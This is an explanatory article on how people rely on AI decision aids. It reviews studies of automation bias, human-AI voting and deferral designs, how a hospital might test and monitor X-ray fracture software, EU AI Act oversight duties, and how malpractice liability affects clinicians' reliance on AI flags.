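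The AI was right 77% of the time. At that rate, its advice produced a net gain of about 3 points, and it would have broken even at an accuracy of about 49%. These figures are calculated from a statistical model's estimates and have no published margin of error. They also average over very different tasks. The AI's accuracy ranged from 52% on news headlines to 87% on hotel reviews, while unaided people were right 51% of the time on hotel reviews and 88% on book reviews.

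The gain and the loss are both much smaller than in Skitka's flight simulator or Dell'Acqua's brand case, mainly because people in these datasets usually ignored the AI when it disagreed with them.

### More errors from ignoring advice than from following it

People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

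In every 100 judgments, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in about 13. At the published rates, people corrected about 7 of their 21 mistakes, left 14 uncorrected, and gave up 2 or 3 of their 13 right answers. They therefore lost roughly five times as many correct answers by relying on the AI too little as by relying on it too much, so making them more sceptical of AI would have addressed the smaller problem.

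People's reluctance to switch answers may come partly from how researchers collected the data, since participants in several experiments had to answer before seeing the advice. In four datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to use the difference between the groups to infer how often people switched. They recorded the switching rate as zero where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, which may make people look more reluctant to switch than they were.

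The form of the advice also affects how much people rely on it. Most of these tools gave a verdict or a probability with no supporting argument. The physicians described earlier accepted far more of an LLM's answers, right and wrong, when it cited a source, so finding that people under-rely on unsupported verdicts doesn't mean they under-rely on an LLM that gives arguments for its answers.

### Willingness to accept advice and the ability to judge it

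People who keep 80% of their right answers when given wrong advice may be judging the advice well, or they may be rejecting 80% of all advice without reading it. To tell these apart, Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish a faint signal from noise.

The model assumes that conflicting advice strikes a person as more or less credible. Right advice seems more credible on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some wrong advice seems better than some right advice. The person accepts whatever exceeds a certain threshold of credibility. Two numbers then describe their behaviour:

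d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice that the person accepts when it conflicts with their own answer (RAIR). F is the share of wrong advice that they accept (1 − RSR). The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

The value of d′ measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The value of c measures reluctance to accept advice, and is positive for people who tend to reject it and negative for people who tend to accept it.

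The pooled rates are 34% for H and 20% for F. Their z values are −0.41 and −0.84, which give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. On average, people were reluctant to take advice and only slightly able to tell when they should. The table shows what would happen if either d′ or c changed while the AI disagreed with people as often as before.

| Response to conflicting advice | d′ | c | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Net gain in accuracy |
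|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the pooled data | 0.43 | 0.63 | 34.0% | 20.0% | 4.5 points |
| No general reluctance | 0.43 | 0 | 58.5% | 41.5% | 6.9 points |
| Best possible willingness | 0.43 | −1.12 | 90.9% | 81.7% | 8.5 points |
| Accepts everything | – | – | 100% | 100% | 8.0 points |
| Same reluctance, better judgment of advice | 1.50 | 0.63 | 54.9% | 8.4% | 10.4 points |

The 4.5 points in the top row differ from the 3 points calculated earlier, probably because the two sets of published figures average the datasets differently. The comparison between rows is more informative than any single value. People could nearly double their gain by accepting more advice, but even at the best acceptance rate, their own judgment of the advice would add only half a point of accuracy over copying the AI every time. A larger improvement would require a higher d′.

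How willing people should be to take advice also depends on whether they or the AI are more accurate. In the hotel-review data, people did barely better than chance and the AI was right 87% of the time, so taking more of its advice would have helped a lot. In the book-review data, people were slightly more accurate than the AI and their willingness to take advice was already close to neutral, so they had little to gain except by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

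People do not seem to adjust their reliance on advice to their own ability. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between weak and strong performers in d′ (how well they tell good advice from bad) or c (their overall tendency to accept or reject advice), although weak performers had more reason to defer. Explanations didn't consistently raise d′.

A display can make people more willing to follow AI advice without helping them tell good advice from bad, as an experiment on used cars shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people assessed prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict did not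 change what they did.

But agreement could not have helped participants judge the advice, because the researchers had chosen cars on which the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations. Outside the laboratory, agreement between independent sources is often a sign that they are right. The experiment shows that people treat agreement as a sign of accuracy without checking whether it is. It does not show how well they would judge advice when agreement does indicate accuracy.

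### A second person instead of advice

If people judge advice badly, one option is to stop asking them to judge it. The alternative that Berger and colleagues tested, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, works as follows:

1. One person and the AI each decide independently, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides without having seen the AI's answer.

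On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, with the last vote skipped when it can't change the result. The researchers calculated how every possible pair of people would have done with the AI, using judgments that people had already made unaided, so they didn't need to run a new experiment.

The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, although the interval included zero in four of them. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Applying the 77% figure to the separate results for right and wrong AI answers gives 5.3 points instead, so the net effect of advice, calculated the same way, could also be off by about a point.

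| Change from unaided accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person with AI advice | +5.5 points | −5.3 points |
| Two people and an AI | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |

The method increases both the gain from correct AI advice and the loss from incorrect advice, because both people must disagree with the AI to overrule it. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person still failed to overrule the AI about half the time, since the cases the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too.

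On the pooled figures, independent voting outperforms advice only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. A good system easily exceeds that, but the method is a serious risk if the AI's accuracy has fallen unnoticed. Independent voting protects people from an AI's persuasive arguments because they never read them, but it gives a manipulated AI a vote in every case.

A second person had to decide in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised people in the comparison had no equivalent help. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having two people rather than from keeping them independent. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of working hours, for instance by having a second advised person decide the harder cases.

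The comparison also depends on who the second person is. In the five datasets where the same people worked both with and without advice, the researchers divided them into thirds by unaided accuracy. The figures below show how much more accurate voting was than giving the first person AI advice.

| First person | Second person from the bottom third | Second person from the middle third | Second person from the top third |
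|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | −1.0 points | +9.3 points | +17.0 points |
| Middle third | −3.3 points | +3.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Top third | −2.9 points | +2.1 points | +5.6 points |

A hospital could have junior doctors make the first decision and send only their disagreements with the AI to a senior colleague. If the second person is a poor judge, the hospital would do better to show the first one the AI's advice. The voting method did worse in three of the 16 comparisons with AI advice that included explanations or other information. All three involved hotel reviews, where a second person could add little more than a guess.

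The calculation doesn't account for how a senior doctor in a real workplace might respond to receiving only disputed cases. She will soon realise that either a person or the AI has already given each possible answer. Knowing this may change how she decides, but the data can't show in which direction because they come from people who never knew of a dispute.

### When a person and an AI beat both alone

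Voting can achieve complementary performance, but most systems that offer advice do not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results measured on different scales, they divided each difference in average performance by the spread of individual scores, which gives a measure called Hedges' g.

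People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on who was stronger:

| Better performer alone | Combination compared with that performer |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks from one study. Both tasks used the same screen and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it.

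A simple calculation supports their interpretation. Someone who accepts a fixed share of the AI's answers at random will score between their own accuracy and the AI's. On hotel reviews, a person who accepted 78% of its answers at random would reach the observed 69% accuracy, so the improvement required no ability to tell right advice from wrong. On birds, random acceptance would have lowered people's accuracy from 81%, so to reach 90% they must have followed the AI mainly where it was right. Some participants saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of picture, which may have helped them do this.

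People are best at supervising an AI that performs worse than they do, but organisations mostly want one that performs better. Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two alone is a demanding standard, though, because an organisation has to know beforehand which one is better. It may also need a person to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons, and then it is more relevant to test whether the person does better with the AI than without it.

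Most of those experiments predate the wide use of LLMs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). So newer systems have not closed this gap, at least in published experiments.

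Explanations made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, but in the later one people gained more from AI that explained its answers. The later analysis also found better results when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Both of these later findings are correlations across experiments that differ in many other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The higher average could also come from people accepting more advice, whether right or wrong.

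### Deciding before seeing the advice

Organisations that keep one person in charge could still ask that person to decide before seeing the AI's answer. In theory, someone who has already worked through the evidence is less likely to be anchored by a wrong suggestion and better prepared to criticise it.

Many public systems show officials an assessment and ask them to confirm or change it. One is RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The two figures are hard to compare because the 3.2% covers all ratings and the 18% covers only the high ones.

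The researchers simulated this arrangement with 150 people in Spain. Each read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the correct rating in the first two cases and the opposite one in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first. The table shows the share who were right in the third case.

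| Order | Own judgment | Confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment first | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| AI's rating first | 36.8% | 34.2% |

The 66.2% is in effect an unaided baseline, because the people who decided first had not yet seen the wrong rating for that case. The difference between 66.2% and 36.8% therefore does not prove that deciding first protects people. Once this group saw the rating, its accuracy fell by 23 points and was no longer significantly higher than the other group's.

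Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten ended up giving the AI's answer, while 32 gave the right verdict and 32 chose "medium". Wrong advice mostly moved people to the middle option, so a study that counted only those who accepted the AI's answer would have missed most of the harm.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave similar results. Among those who judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, 31.3% made correct final judgments in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the rating first. The cases were deliberately easy, so participants had little to gain from correct advice, and it did not significantly improve their own judgments in this experiment.

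Two other experiments, both cited by Agudo and colleagues, were more encouraging about having people answer before they see the advice. In Green and Chen's experiment, people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested were most accurate when they gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing food, people who answered first were less likely to follow wrong advice, though some still did. But the physicians in Everett's study scored about the same whether they saw GPT-4's analysis before or after answering.

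The evidence therefore doesn't support relying on order alone. Agudo and colleagues conclude that a person should decide, the AI should flag possible mistakes, and someone else should resolve disagreements, which is close to the voting method.

### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

Advice can also appear less often. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man, much like checking a passport. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

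In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it 26.5% of the time, and they followed it more often when they had asked, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. With advice on request, people made more mistakes where the AI was right and somewhat fewer where it was wrong, although the decrease was not statistically significant.

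In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could also request its similarity score for the two faces. Those who requested the score were less likely to follow the AI, which suggests that they asked because they already doubted it. Their doubts led them to reject correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and seeing the score did not reassure them.

In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the verdict on screen from the start. For other pairs they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues report that people followed the advice less often when they answered first, and conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

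That comparison is misleading on its own. When people see advice only after disagreeing with it, they always have a reason to reject it, so they are bound to follow less of it. Accuracy over all the pairs, calculated from the published shares of each kind of error, gives a different result.

| Arrangement | AI right | AI wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
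| Advice shown from the start | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Advice shown only after a disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |

Showing the AI's verdict only after a disagreement produced a larger gain when the AI was right, and a larger loss when it was wrong, than showing it from the start. People may pay more attention to a message that appears only when there is a problem than to one that appears every time. The AI had to be right about 66% of the time for selective advice to break even, compared with about 37% for advice from the start, measured against the same baseline. These figures are uncertain because the overall difference between the two arrangements was not significant and the AI was wrong on only three of the pairs each person saw in each arrangement.

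These participants were better at judging advice than people in the pooled data. They accepted 59% of the correct verdicts that contradicted their own and 16% of the incorrect ones, for a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.43 in the pooled data. Anyone can look at two faces again, and doing so may show whether the advice is right. The participants were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice.

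But on about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, the person made the same mistake, so no advice appeared to prompt a second look. The voting method has the same weakness. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the person and the AI were both wrong in roughly 10 of every 100 judgments, and the method would have accepted their shared answer without consulting anyone else. These cases made up nearly a third of all the mistakes that people made alone.

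## Testing and deploying a decision aid

A hospital can't determine from pooled results whether a particular aid will help its own staff. Suppose a hospital is considering software that indicates to radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, whether an image of a hand or arm shows a fracture. The supplier expects it to be right on 80% of the hospital's X-rays. The hospital can use published results for similar software to make a first estimate of what to expect.

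*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested such software on 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, most of them in the UK and Ireland. Each judged up to three examinations from a set of 21. They first answered without the AI, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, and finally saw its verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The table compares their first and last answers.

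| Participants | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when it was wrong | Break-even accuracy | Net effect if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 26% | +9.8 points |
| Students | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 42% | +8.5 points |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 points | 4.3 points | 23% | +10.9 points |

The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. That accuracy was still above break-even for both groups. The last column is based on the assumption that radiographers would respond to better software in the same way.

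The loss from incorrect advice is much less certain than the gain from correct advice. The gain was statistically significant, but Rainey and colleagues don't report the loss as significant, and its size depends on the averaging method. They averaged over examinations, which gives a loss of 9.6 points for students. Pooling all the students' answers instead gives a loss of 6.4 points and a gain of 11.3, for a break-even accuracy of 36%.

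A different study would have led the hospital to expect less benefit from the aid. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions with a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.2 points on one set of cases and 16.5 on another, similar to the radiographers' gain. But wrong advice lowered it by 24 points, so the AI's break-even accuracy was 65% using the first gain and 59% using the second. The practitioners' confidence rose even after wrong advice.

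### Weighing missed fractures against false alarms

The estimate so far gives every mistake equal weight. Rainey and colleagues also report results separately for X-rays with and without a fracture. About 30% of the images in the collection they drew on showed a fracture. At that rate, their results imply the following changes for every 1,000 X-rays.

| Participants | Fractures found | False alarms |
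|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 fewer | 71 fewer |
| Qualified radiographers | 49 more | 5 fewer |

The aid helped the qualified radiographers regardless of how the hospital weighs missed fractures against false alarms. With the aid, the students made 61 fewer mistakes in total but missed 10 more fractures. If a missed fracture is more than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm, the aid made the students' work worse overall.

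More accurate software would not necessarily solve this. Suppose the new aid finds only 35% of fractures but correctly clears more than 99% of X-rays without one. It is still right 80% of the time, because most X-rays show no fracture. If right advice raises students' accuracy by 13 points and wrong advice lowers it by 9.6, on both kinds of X-ray, then for every 1,000 X-rays they would miss about five more fractures and raise 90 fewer false alarms than without the aid. The hospital therefore needs to measure gains and losses separately for patients with and without a fracture, and agree on how to weigh them before it sees the results.

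A test of a decision aid should also assess each part of the display separately. In one study, students' accuracy on X-rays with a fracture fell significantly after they saw the AI's heatmap and rose again after they saw its verdict. Since everyone saw the heatmap first, the students might have found more fractures with the verdict alone.

### The same cases with and without advice

The hospital should test the aid with its own X-rays, on the screens its staff normally use. More than 40% of Rainey's participants viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone, which may partly explain why they were right only about half the time without AI.

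The test also needs unaided readings of the same X-rays, because the cases the AI gets wrong may be harder or easier than the rest. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary-care physicians and medical students to diagnose photographs of 21 eardrums. The participants diagnosed all 21 without help, then again in a different order with probabilities they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set these probabilities to favour the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

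| Clinical experience | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |
| Everyone | 67% | 83% | 41% | 25% |

Even without advice, participants did much worse on the three images that the AI got wrong. Compared with unaided performance on the same group of images, the gain from correct advice and the loss from incorrect advice were both 16 points, so break-even accuracy was 50%. Using the overall unaided average of 64% as the baseline for both groups would give a gain of 19 points, a loss of 39, and a break-even accuracy of 67%.

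The most experienced physicians' accuracy on the three images fell by 20 points, more than any other group's, because it was the highest to begin with. In relative terms, their accuracy fell by about a third and the medical students' by half.

Three images are too few for a reliable estimate of the loss. The gain is also uncertain, because the researchers' counts of individual decisions imply that accuracy with correct advice was 78% rather than 83%. Using 78% would raise break-even accuracy to about 61%.

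Without AI, the radiographers were instead right more often on examinations the AI got wrong (62.3%) than on those it got right (49.2%). A hospital can't know beforehand whether the AI will err more on cases its staff find hard, so it can't correct for difficulty by assuming that it will.

### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

A net change in accuracy can hide large effects in both directions, so the hospital should count both the wrong answers its readers correct and the right answers they change to wrong ones. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports both numbers. Three ear specialists and ten trainees diagnosed 100 ear images without AI, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI's predictions. Between the two sessions, 384 wrong answers became right and 46 right answers became wrong, and accuracy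 rose by 26 percentage points.

Separating the answers by whether the AI was right shows where the spoiled ones came from. The breakdown follows from the published counts.

| AI's prediction | Readings | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,235 | 379 | 33 | +28.0 points |
| Wrong | 65 | 5 | 13 | −12.3 points |

Break-even accuracy was therefore about 31%, far below the AI's accuracy of 95%. Wrong advice can explain at most 13 of the 46 answers that changed from correct to wrong. In the other 33 cases, the reader's first diagnosis and the AI's were both correct, but the reader gave a wrong answer three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to readers' ordinary inconsistency.

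People can also abandon right answers within one session without being given wrong advice. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024) reports that physicians in another study abandoned a right answer that the AI shared in 3.9% of cases, perhaps because the AI's explanations were unrealistic. A hospital that counted every change from a right answer to a wrong one as over-reliance would therefore overstate the harm from wrong advice. It could ask some staff to read the same X-rays twice without the aid to measure how often answers change anyway.

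Readers' inconsistency can also turn wrong answers into right ones, and practice can increase the number of these corrections. All of Yi's readers worked alone first and then with the AI, so some of the 384 corrections may reflect what they learned in between. If half of the hospital's readers start with the aid and half without it, practice will affect both conditions about equally. A gap of several weeks between sessions, like the one in the aneurysm experiment, makes readers less likely to remember individual images.

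Recording a first answer just before the advice appears is quicker and shows which answers change. But answering first can also affect how well people use the advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, although the two groups' overall scores were similar. If the hospital plans to show the advice from the start, it should test that too, and use the recorded first answers mainly to understand how people respond to disagreement.

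### How many errors the test needs

A small test may include very little wrong advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision aid for autism. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the aid was right and never when it was wrong. The published percentages imply that they made only four decisions with wrong advice. Four failures out of four are compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 60%, so the result does not show that trainees depended completely on the aid.

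The hospital can estimate how many readings it needs. Suppose wrong advice turns 20% of all answers from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 12 percentage points. Measuring that drop to within 5 points takes about 400 readings with wrong advice. If the software is right on 80% of X-rays, a random sample would need about 2,000 readings to include that many, or 100 from each of 20 radiographers. Different radiographers often make the same mistake on the same X-ray, so spreading the readings over many X-rays gives more information than having everyone read the same few.

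Adding X-rays that the software gets wrong would shorten the test. The hospital could still calculate the net effect by applying the measured gain and loss to the software's real error rate. But radiographers who see the software fail every few minutes may become more suspicious of it than they would in ordinary work. In Rainey's study, average trust in AI on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified staff.

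A two-stage test would deal with both problems. The first stage would include many software errors, to show how wrong advice affects radiographers' decisions. The second would be a trial run at the realistic error rate, with specialists checking the results before anyone acts on them. If radiographers miss a larger share of the software's errors in the trial run than in the first stage, then the first stage's estimate of the accuracy lost to wrong advice is too low.

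### Choosing which X-rays get advice

An aid that passes the test doesn't have to advise on every X-ray. The hospital now knows how accurate its readers and the software are on different kinds of image. Where both are reliable, advice adds little. The hospital could show the software's advice on images where the software is much more accurate than the readers, and hide it where the readers are much more accurate. Where both often fail, the patient needs a specialist or a different scan.

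Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, provide a more exact way to choose, based on how well people decide at each level of AI confidence:

1. Have the AI give each case a probability, and adjust the scale so that 70% of the cases rated at 70% really are positive.
2. Show people these probabilities and record how often they decide correctly at each one.
3. Compare that with the accuracy of the AI alone. If it gives a probability of 80% or 20%, for example, it will be right 80% of the time.
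4. Let the AI decide where it is more accurate, and give people the remaining cases, with whatever information about the AI's probability helps them most.

They tried this with 1,501 people online, who judged whether statements were true with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of several arrangements, then tested them on new participants.

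| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

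GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements between people and the AI improved on that. Showing people the probabilities for their share as well added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because people learn very little from a probability close to 50%. Evidence without a verdict, which helped the DeepMind fact-checkers at first, might be more useful in such cases.

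Three probability levels worked as well as exact probabilities. A hospital could therefore use a simple signal like Qazi's traffic light, provided it has checked what each colour means on its own X-rays.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which other cases they receive. This was not quite true in the experiment, where people without AI did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people. The assumption could fail more seriously in a hospital, where the software and the radiographers look at the same image and may be misled by the same shadow.

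A hospital also can't use the cut-offs of 33% and 69%, which apply to untrained people checking statements. Those participants gave the AI's advice too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The radiologists in the researchers' earlier experiment also gave the AI too little weight, but not because they were overconfident.

The hospital also shouldn't use accuracy alone to decide what to automate. Suppose the software gives 1,000 X-rays a 3% probability of a fracture, and 30 of them do show one. If the software clears them all, it misses 30 fractures and is right 97% of the time. Radiographers reading the same X-rays might find 20 of the fractures but raise 50 false alarms, so they're right 94% of the time. The radiographers are less accurate, but they're the better choice if a missed fracture does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

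Radiologists seem to raise many false alarms on images that AI confidently rates as low-risk. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* divided cases into those AI could reliably flag, those it could reliably clear, and a grey zone between. Radiologists were least accurate on the cases that AI rated low-risk with the most confidence. Automating those cases could spare patients unnecessary tests, but only if the AI's low-risk ratings prove reliable at the hospital using it.

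### After a software update

Even an update that improves the software can make a good workflow obsolete. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to estimate what would happen on a sample of 5,000 statements if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
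| Best division between people and AI | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who made every decision with GPT-4o's help were slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone. People who made every decision with the newer model's help would be more accurate than those using GPT-4o, but less accurate than the newer model alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The estimates may also understate the newer model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

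An update can raise the software's average accuracy and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version of the X-ray software is right on 800 of 1,000 stored images and the new one on 830. The new version may have fixed 70 errors and introduced 40. If those 40 are X-rays that radiographers read well alone, the loss on wrong advice could rise. Before installing an update, the hospital should run both versions on the same stored images and examine every image on which they differ. It should also check that predictions given a 70% probability are still correct about 70% of the time, and repeat part of the reader test, since staff may check the advice less once they hear that the software has improved.

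The software can get worse without an update, for instance when the hospital buys a new scanner. A monthly check of 200 randomly chosen X-rays would measure its accuracy to within about five or six percentage points, enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70% but not to 77%. The sample has to include X-rays on which the software and the radiographer agreed, or the hospital will never find the fractures that both missed.

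### Keeping unaided skill

The same monitoring can show whether staff are losing the ability to work without AI. In the 2025 colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, doctors working unaided found adenomas about a fifth less often after AI became routine. The drop is a reason to watch for skill loss, though AI may not have caused it.

A hospital could easily mistake skill loss for a growing benefit from a decision aid. Suppose that when the aid is introduced, radiographers are right 70% of the time alone and 80% with it, a gain of 10 percentage points. Two years later, they are right 64% of the time alone and still 80% with the aid. The gain now looks like 16 points, but patients receive no better decisions than before, and they will receive worse ones whenever the software breaks down. The hospital should therefore compare later results with both the original and current unaided accuracy.

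To measure radiographers' current skill, the hospital could hide the software's advice on a small random share of X-rays until the radiographer has recorded an answer. The radiographer would then see the advice and could change the answer before anyone treats the patient. The hospital could regularly count how many wrong answers radiographers corrected after seeing the advice and how many right answers they changed to wrong ones. Staff would also get some practice at reading X-rays alone. The unaided answers would not show how skilled the radiographers would have been if they had never used the software.

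Students need particular attention because they may never acquire the skill. Yi and colleagues warn that habitual use of AI during training may affect how independent diagnostic skills develop, but they couldn't test this in two sessions. The hospital could compare students who use the aid from the start with students who spend their first months reading without it. Both groups would need to take the same unaided test at the end of the year.

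### What European law requires

The EU AI Act classes some AI systems, including many medical devices, as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

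The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to the X-ray software.

Article 14 does not limit the loss from wrong advice or require a comparison with unaided staff. A supplier might therefore try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning and some training, although there is only weak evidence that awareness is enough. Training that explained automation errors did not help Skitka's students notice more of the problems that the monitor did not flag. The hospital's own test would show whether people can overrule the software when they should, which is closer to what the article is meant to achieve.

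### How liability can encourage over-reliance

A radiographer or doctor may be afraid to overrule the software even when free to do so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented simulated malpractice cases to mock jurors. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

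These trials were simulated, and there are few real court decisions to compare them with. But fear of a lawsuit can affect doctors' decisions whether or not real juries would behave the same way. Suppose a radiologist examines a flagged scan and concludes that the chance of a bleed is only 2%. If missing a bleed would do 30 times as much harm as a needless follow-up, the expected harm is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 from dismissing the flag and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 from following it, so the radiologist should dismiss it. If the prospect of a lawsuit doubles the weight the radiologist gives to a miss, the 0.6 becomes 1.2, and following the flag becomes safer for the radiologist, although dismissing it is still better for the patient.

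A radiologist who accepts a flag that is probably wrong is then making a deliberate decision, and explaining automation bias won't change it. Bernstein worries that this pressure will lead doctors to order more follow-up scans and examinations, which raise costs and make patients anxious. In the aneurysm experiment, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted. A patient with a missed bleed is also far more likely to sue than one who had an unnecessary scan.

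Liability could lead radiologists to raise more false alarms when the software wrongly flags something, but also to miss more disease when it flags nothing. If jurors are more lenient towards a radiologist whose reading matched the software's, radiologists have less to fear from missing something the software also missed, and less reason to keep searching.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate may reduce the pressure, since fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew it. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, though doctors may not have time to do it. The records from the hospital's test and monthly checks show how often a flag turns out to be false, so they would be useful in court as well as in the clinic. A short note on why the radiologist dismissed a flag would show that someone had considered it.

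The American Medical Association wants laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The effect of such laws on over-reliance would depend on whom they protect. A law that protected only doctors who followed the software would give them another reason to accept wrong advice. To remove that incentive, the law would also have to protect a doctor who overruled the software after a careful examination and was wrong.
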